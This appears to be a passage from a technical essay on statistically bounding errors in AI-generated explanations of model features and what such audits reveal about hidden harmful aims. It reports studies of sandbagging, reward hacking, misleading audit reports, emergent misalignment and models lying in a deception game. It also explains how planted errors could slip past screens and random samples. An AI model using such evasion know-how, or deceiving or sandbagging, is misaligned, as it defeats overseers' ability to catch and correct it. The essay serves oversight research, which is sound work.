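The weak point is the catch rate, the share of all wrong explanations that the screen flags. After reading the 10,000 flagged explanations, the team knows that it found nine errors but not how many the screen missed. Sampling the rest barely helps. If one error remains among the 990,000 unflagged explanations, a sample of 3,000 will contain no errors 99.7% of the time. If the screen caught only one error in ten, 81 remain, and the sample will still contain no errors 78% of the time. The team can conclude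 from the nine errors and a clean sample of 3,000 only that the screen caught at least about 1% of the errors, because up to about 990 could remain, as in the earlier elusion test.

To measure the catch rate directly, the team needs wrong explanations that it found without the screen, because any screen would score 100% on the errors it flagged. If the screen flags all of them, 29 such examples are enough to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of wrong explanations. With only ten examples, nine of them flagged, the lower limit is 61%. But if ten explanations in a million are wrong, people would have to read about 2.9 million, chosen at random, to find 29 wrong ones.

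Planted errors are the usual substitute for real ones, but they may not resemble them. This is also a weakness when testing reviewers, but it is worse for rare errors. Auditors can make plants more realistic by comparing them with real errors when those are common, but they have to guess what an error looks like if nobody has seen one. A screen that catches 95 of 100 planted errors has a high catch rate for the kinds of errors its developers imagined, but its catch rate for real errors may be different.

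Hall and Thompson (2026) faced the same difficulty in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, which tested how well several language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, could find misbehaviour in transcripts of AI agents at work. METR had collected the transcripts, and people had labelled them. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had produced most of the sandbagging cases deliberately, typically by telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning, so the 80% may not apply to a model that sandbags on its own.

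Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors seem extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where someone needs to catch nearly every case. A calculation for explanations supports the second conclusion. Suppose a screen with the same rates, catching 80% of wrong explanations and flagging 5% of correct ones, checked a million explanations of which ten were wrong. It would flag about 50,000 correct explanations and eight wrong ones. People would need over 10,000 hours to read them all, but they would find all eight flagged errors, compared with an average of 0.5 in a random sample of the same size. Keeping the flagged group to 10,000 would require a false alarm rate of 1%, and the screen would then presumably catch fewer errors.

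The first half holds only for fairly common errors. Human verdicts on a sample can correct for the screen's mistakes when the error rate is 4%. But if there are only ten errors in a million explanations, misjudging the screen's false alarm rate by a thousandth of a percentage point would change the estimated number of false flags by ten, more than the number of real errors the screen had found.

The benefit of combining several screens depends on whether they tend to miss the same errors. If three screens each missed 10% of errors independently, only one error in 1,000 would escape all three. Aircraft engineers applied the same idea to software: separate teams wrote three versions of a program, and the system followed the majority. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails on one input in a million, and the program runs once a second. If failures are independent, the chance that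 the system fails in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

In the best-known experiment on whether programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Wrong explanations surely also differ in how hard they are to catch. All three screens could therefore miss the same errors, up to 10% of the total, and measuring this overlap for rare errors would again require examples of those errors.

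### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Reviewers can also get around the limit by grading each explanation instead of passing or failing it. Even when every explanation in a sample passes, some come closer to failing than others. The pattern among the worst grades might indicate how bad the worst explanations in a million are.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method of this kind for harmful answers. Developers test a model on perhaps 1,000 queries before release, but users will send it millions. For each test query, the method first measures the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It may be tiny and still be above zero. The method then converts p into a score,

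ψ = −log(−log p),

and takes the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that far enough out, the share of queries scoring above ψ often follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

This is a straight line, so the last step is to fit it to the ten points and extend it. With 1,000 test queries, the data reach the top 0.1%. Extending the line by a factor of 100 gives a forecast for the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query in 100,000.

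Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of the highest probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The results are accurate enough to warn a developer of future problems, but not to serve as a guarantee.

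In a simplified example, suppose reviewers measure the share of test passages on which each of 1,000 explanations fails. They find that 10% of explanations fail on more than a tenth of their passages, 1% on more than two tenths and 0.1% on more than three tenths. The percentage of explanations falls tenfold at each step. If this pattern continues, one explanation in a million fails on more than six tenths of its passages.

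The forecast holds only if the worst explanations have the same kind of fault as the other bad ones. Suppose ten explanations in the million are wrong for an unrelated reason and fail on more than nine tenths of their passages. The line predicts that only one explanation in a billion fails that often, and the sample would almost certainly include none of the ten. A label that wrongly describes a dangerous feature as harmless may well be an error of this unrelated kind. It might even fail on very few passages, if the feature's dangerous use is rare.

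Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. An audit meets this condition if its sample is random. They also need the ten highest scores to lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold, and they acknowledge that a test set may be too small for that. Their longest forecasts covered three powers of ten, as would a forecast from 1,000 explanations to a million. They could go no further because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean generating billions of queries. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that a reliability model's accuracy at measurable failure rates gives little reason to trust it at rates too low to measure.

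Researchers have also tried to estimate very small probabilities without waiting for the event to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low probability estimation as the problem of efficiently estimating how often a model's output has some property when its inputs come from a given distribution. A property with a probability well below 1/n will almost never appear in n random inputs, so a sample much smaller than 10 billion can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from a far smaller one.

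A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), breaks the rare event into a series of more likely ones. It sets increasing score levels and estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one below. If there are six levels and each has a 10% chance, the event has a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million. The study covers probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It also proposes a way to score such estimates, because underestimates may hide real failures and overestimates waste auditing effort.

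The methods in both studies need a property that a program can check, and the ladder also needs a supply of inputs at every level. An audit of a catalogue has neither, because people have to judge whether an explanation is wrong, and the million explanations are a fixed list, so nobody can generate more of the nearly wrong ones. These methods might be more useful for a single important feature. If auditors trust a program to decide which passages the feature's explanation covers, they could estimate how often the feature is active on text outside it, even if this happens once in 10 million passages.

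### Errors placed on purpose

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but a person or a model could also put wrong explanations into the catalogue deliberately. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that language models can learn during training to write misleading accounts of the models they examine.

The bound on the number of errors still holds when the errors are deliberate, as long as the auditors draw the sample after the explanations are final and nobody could have predicted the draw. Fifty-nine deliberate errors are as unlikely to escape a 5% sample as 59 accidental ones. But if whoever writes the explanations knows in advance which ones people will read, they can put every error elsewhere, and a clean sample no longer limits how many errors there could be. The laboratory should therefore publish a digital fingerprint of the finished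 catalogue, which would reveal any later change, and only then choose the random numbers, for example by rolling dice in front of witnesses.

The bound counts every wrong explanation equally, so it doesn't limit the harm they cause. An accidental error usually falls on an unimportant feature, because most features are unimportant, but someone placing errors on purpose would choose the few features that matter and could keep the number of errors small. With 3,000 random reviews, up to 17 errors have at least a 95% chance of all escaping. With 50,000 reviews, only a single error has that chance, and there is a 40% chance that a reviewer sees at least one of ten errors. Larger samples therefore have some value as a deterrent, especially if one discovery leads to a wider search.

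The ways around the limit are less dependable against deliberate errors. Someone who plants errors may know how the screen works and avoid the explanations it would flag, so a catch rate measured on accidental errors no longer applies. Tail extrapolation assumes that errors follow the pattern of ordinary mistakes, and deliberate errors don't have to. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about users who adapt their queries to the model. Reviewers may also be less sensitive to errors designed to get past them, and in that case even the bound on the number of errors is too low.

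For the features that matter most, the laboratory can avoid sampling. If it has ranked features by evidence from outside the explanations, it can have people review the explanations of the top 500. This takes about 104 hours, the same as reviewing a random sample of 500. Having a second reviewer check each explanation independently would add another 104 hours. No error on the list can be missed because of the random draw, but an important feature that the evidence failed to pick out will be checked only if the random sample includes it.

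## What an error bound says about the model itself

An error bound describes a list of explanations, but a safety team wants to know about the model. Suppose a laboratory shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of its million explanations are wrong, and a search through all of them finds nothing that sounds like a harmful aim. The laboratory could not conclude from this alone that the model has no such aim. Drawing that conclusion would be an example of what researchers sometimes call enumerative safety, the attempt to rule out a danger by listing every feature.

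### From the list to the model

The conclusion follows only if four further premises are true:

- The listed components include everything a harmful aim would need.
- The aim does not depend on the explanations that may still be wrong, of which there could be 1,000.
- Correct explanations of the separate components would reveal what the model does as a whole.
- Explanations that passed on the test passages also hold for the inputs the model meets in use.

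A random sample of explanations can't establish any of these. Coverage depends on the dictionaries, which leave part of the model's activations unexplained, and layers without a dictionary have no explanations.

Whether the explanations hold in use depends on how closely the test passages resemble real inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the field, describes researchers who thought a feature meant "God" and then found it active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. A model might also have a harmful behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. If the phrase never occurs in the recorded text, the feature that detects it will have no explanation, or one based on whatever else activates it.

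The other two premises need more discussion, because there is now some experimental evidence on both.

### If a harmful aim needs many components

The best argument for spot-checks is that if every feature involved in a hidden aim had a wrong explanation, a random sample would probably include one of them. A hidden aim seems too complicated for a single feature, because the model would have to recognise when nobody is watching, choose actions that serve the aim and avoid mentioning it, and different features would presumably do each of these jobs. A catalogue that covers many layers may also list the same pattern many times, as with the label "plural nouns", which appeared in 18 layers. With a 5% sample of the million features and perfect reviewers, 59 wrongly explained features are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one. With reviewers who catch 60% of errors, it takes 99.

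This argument needs no theory of what the harmful features look like or where they are, but it does need a very large sample. With 3,000 reviews instead of 50,000, the 59 becomes about 1,000.

The argument also counts only wrongly explained features. A harmful mechanism might use hundreds of features for ordinary jobs such as reading the prompt and forming sentences, and the explanations of those could all be correct. For the mechanism to go undetected, only the explanations that would otherwise reveal its aim have to be wrong.

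### How few features can carry a harmful behaviour

The closest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to give incorrect advice. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

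To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on a set of test prompts, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would misbehave. Ten features had the strongest effect. Weakening these ten in the misbehaving models reduced the misbehaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four smaller models, with dictionaries of about 131,000 or 262,000 features. They tested 25 to 39 candidates per model and found four to nine that could make the model misbehave. One feature in Gemma 3 27B is normally active when a user tries to turn the assistant "uncensored" or "evil", and strengthening it alone made 62% of the model's answers misaligned. Fine-tuning the same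 model on harmful advice had produced at most 35%. In three of the models, the researchers also tried 50 random features from the same pool, and on average 0.2% of answers or fewer were misaligned.

The table shows how often a random 5% sample would catch at least one of these features, assuming that all their explanations were wrong.

| Features involved | Number | Caught by perfect reviewers | Caught at 60% sensitivity |
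|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest feature in Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 5% | 3% |
| All those found in Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19% | 11% |
| All those found in Gemma 3 27B | 9 | 37% | 24% |
| The ten in GPT-4o | 10 | 40% | 26% |
| Hypothetical | 59 | 95% | 83% |
| Hypothetical | 99 | 99% | 95% |

For GPT-4o, reviewing a 5% sample of the dictionary's 2.1 million explanations would mean 105,000 reviews and take about 22,000 hours, with at best a 40% chance of finding any of the 10 features in question. A 0.1% error bound on that dictionary would still allow 2,100 wrong explanations, 210 times the number of features in question.

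These counts could be too low, because Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest features and Vetter and colleagues mostly tested features whose explanations already looked suspicious. A feature that can cause misbehaviour when strengthened may also be only part of what a fine-tuned model uses. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, weakening the feature that had caused the most misalignment did not reliably undo the effects of fine-tuning.

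The behaviour is also fairly crude. Suggesting bank robbery is overt, and a concealed long-term aim may well depend on more features. Researchers also induced the behaviour deliberately. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this problem for auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour that someone has trained into a model. Tools that help in these games may not help as much with behaviours that arise naturally. The experiments still show that some harmful behaviour can depend on very few features, though not that every harmful aim would fit into ten. That is enough to defeat the argument for spot-checks, which assumes that harmful behaviour must depend on many features.

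### Whether a reviewer would notice

A reviewer who drew one of GPT-4o's ten features might see nothing wrong with it. Some have alarming descriptions, such as "toxic persona", but others are described as "understatement", "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration". These descriptions may accurately describe the text that activates the features. If so, a reviewer who tests explanations against inputs would be right to pass them, and the features would not count among the 59. Wang and colleagues found out what the features do only by strengthening them. Vetter and colleagues chose features by their explanations, and they acknowledge that this may overlook relevant ones whose explanations sound harmless.

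Even if the reviewer fails the explanation, perhaps for being too vague, nothing marks it as more serious than the other wrong explanations in the sample. If 4% of the million explanations are wrong, a 5% sample contains about 2,000 wrong ones. People also miss many flaws in similar tasks. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that human auditors missed 74% of the planted sabotage, and that finding one flaw did not ensure that they found others.

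A laboratory could respond by testing the effect of every feature whose explanation fails. Vetter and colleagues measured misalignment by asking a model eight open-ended questions, sampling 30 answers to each and having another model grade them. Doing this for 2,000 features would take 480,000 answers at each strength setting, which software could generate and grade. But the test would reveal only the kinds of harm that the questions bring out. Wang and colleagues say that their case was relatively easy because they already knew about the behaviour and had prompts that reliably produced it.

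Their results also suggest that ranking features before review uses reviewers' time better than sampling at random. They ranked features by how much their activity had risen on the fine-tuning data, without using any test for misbehaviour, and four of the most relevant features were in the top 100. Reading 100 explanations takes about 21 hours. A random sample of 105,000 features would contain, on average, 0.5 of the ten features. The ranking requires two versions of a model to compare. It worked here after a brief, narrow round of training, so it may work less well when a model's whole training history is under suspicion.

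### When every explanation is correct

Even an error-free catalogue could describe a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one equally well. The features that Vetter and colleagues identified existed before the harmful fine-tuning, and the same dictionary describes the model before and after it. Yet the models they fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those fine-tuned on good advice. The harmful fine-tuning had changed how strongly the features were active, which a list of explanations does not record.

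A search for harmful-sounding explanations should always find some. A model trained on novels and internet arguments will have features for villains and manipulation, which it needs to understand a crime story. An explanation such as "manipulative language" is therefore weak evidence that the model manipulates anyone. If a search of a million explanations found nothing of this kind, the most likely reason would be that the explainer works poorly.

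Conversely, a model can misbehave while the obvious features are mostly inactive. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game in which models could win by lying about their faction, and all 38 models tested did so. In the models that the researchers examined with sparse autoencoders, features automatically labelled as related to deception were seldom active during the lies, and turning them up or down did not stop the lying.

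There are at least two possible explanations for this. The labels may be wrong, which a good spot-check would expose. Or the labels may be right about the text that activates those features, while the lying depends on a combination of features with other, equally accurate labels, in which case a lower error rate would not help. Another of the study's results suggests that combinations do matter. In a scenario about insider trading, the pattern of activity across many features, without any labels, carried some information about the behaviour, though not yet enough to control it.

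### The dispute over partial checks

Some researchers think that checking part of a model is nearly worthless for safety. John Wentworth, who explains his research on how minds form concepts in AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), argued this on an online forum. Another commenter had suggested that a traitor would find it harder to plan a coup if others could check some of his notes. Wentworth replied that, for alignment, most of an interpretability technique's value comes from being able to guarantee that nobody has missed anything.

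His main reason is that people will act on what the technique shows. If they keep trying new designs until it shows no problems, they may select a design whose problems it misses. He thinks partial interpretability is useful mainly if it leads to a more complete method.

Retraining a model until it passes review carries the same danger as regenerating explanations until a batch passes. Suppose every model a laboratory trains has a harmful aim that involves ten wrongly explained features, and the laboratory trains a new model whenever reviewers find at least one of them. Perfect reviewers checking a 5% sample will do so 40% of the time, so the laboratory will accept a harmful model after fewer than two attempts on average.

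The usual reply is to concede that there can be no guarantee. The forum post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that rigorously proving that a model contains no deception seems incredibly hard, since researchers can't know that they didn't just miss it. It proposes the more modest goal of maximising the chance of catching misalignment and making deception riskier for the AI. On this view, a method can be well worth using on early powerful systems even if it would fail on much more capable ones.

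A spot-check that finds no sign of a harmful aim lowers the probability that the model has one, but often not by much. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a harmful aim involving ten wrongly explained features. Reviewers with 60% sensitivity check 50,000 explanations and find no sign of it. If the aim existed, they would miss all ten features 74% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability falls only to 7.6%. If the aim involved 59 such features, it would fall to 1.8%. Both figures assume that reviewers who caught such an error would also recognise its significance.

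A fall from 10% to 7.6% is small for 10,400 hours of work, and other methods are available. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the AI agent conducting the audits did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers. The same caution about implanted behaviours applies here, but there is little reason to expect random reviews of explanations to do better.

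Partial checks are much more useful for comparing pipelines. If a new explainer cuts the share of wrong explanations from 4% to 2%, a laboratory that reviews about 1,140 explanations from each explainer has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The reviews take about 475 hours in total. Wentworth's objection has less force here, because nobody is using the result to certify a model. A laboratory that chose its explainer this way for years might still end up with one whose mistakes reviewers can't see, so it should change the evidence it gives reviewers from time to time.

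### When a bound expires

A bound applies to one set of explanations for one version of a model, and laboratories change both often. Even a little extra training can make an audit misleading. Vetter and colleagues produced the misaligned models described above with only one pass through 5,400 examples. Wang and colleagues used only about 120 examples of secure code to remove almost all of the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o.

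After brief training like this, most explanations are probably still correct, but a reader can no longer assume that earlier observations of the model's behaviour still apply. Longer training may also change what the features respond to, or create new features that the old dictionary doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues suggest that these cases might need other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for several versions of a model.

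After further training, reviewers can repeat an audit on the new model with the same sample of features, because it is still a random sample of the features on the list. This works only if nobody has specifically corrected the explanations of the sampled features or used the old verdicts to tune the explainer. Between audits, the laboratory could monitor a few important features. In GPT-4o, the "toxic persona" feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while behavioural tests still found no misalignment.

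A new explainer creates a new population, so the old bound says nothing about its output. If the laboratory replaces only some of the explanations, it can keep a weaker bound without any further review. Let U be the old bound and u the share of explanations replaced. In the worst case, all the new explanations are wrong and all the old errors are among those that remain, so the new bound is

U + u.

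If U is 0.1% and the laboratory rewrites 2% of the catalogue, up to 2.1% of the catalogue may be wrong. Reviewing a sample of the new explanations would bring this limit down again.

A change in inputs is the hardest to notice, because neither the model nor the catalogue has changed. A laboratory might audit its explanations on web pages and then sell the model to hospitals, where its inputs are mostly clinical notes. One warning sign would be features that were rarely active in the audit's text but are often active in use. The laboratory can record how often features are active automatically, then have reviewers test a random sample of explanations on passages from the new source.

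### Reporting the result

A figure such as "99.5% of explanations are correct" is hard to judge on its own. Kim and colleagues point out that features have no true explanations to compare against, so "correct" means only that an explanation passed a particular test.

The statement below is for an invented audit of a million explanations. Reviewers found two wrong explanations in a sample of 3,000. Allowing a 2.5% risk of an unlucky sample, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.24% before correcting for missed errors. The reviewers also caught 60 of 100 planted errors, so their sensitivity is at least about 50%, with another 2.5% risk. Dividing 0.24% by 50% gives 0.48%, which the auditors round up to 0.5%.

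> This audit covers 1,000,000 explanations that version 2 of the explainer wrote for features of version 5 of the model. The features come from dictionaries for 20 layers, and each was active at least once in 10 million tokens of web text. An explanation passes if the feature is active on at least 16 of 20 new passages that match the explanation, and at least 16 of 20 passages that activate the feature match the explanation. A program selected the passages by a fixed rule before the review, including passages with weak activations. The test covers only what activates a feature, not what the feature makes the model do. The laboratory published a digital fingerprint of the finished catalogue, then drew 3,000 explanations uniformly at random, a sample size it had fixed in advance. Reviewers replaced none of the 3,000 and counted unresolved cases as wrong. No earlier version of this catalogue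 failed a review. A panel rechecked every explanation that reviewers marked as wrong, and two failed. Without the reviewers' knowledge, the material also contained 100 wrong explanations from earlier audits. The reviewers and panel caught 60 of these, so their sensitivity to errors of this kind is at least about 50%. With 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of the explanations (5,000) are wrong, provided that the remaining errors are no harder to detect than the planted ones. The bound excludes 180,000 features that were never active in the recorded text, the activations that the dictionaries fail to reconstruct, and all other layers. It applies to web text in English, and no longer holds if the laboratory trains the model further, replaces any explanations or uses the model mainly on other kinds of text. The audit did not investigate whether the model has harmful aims.
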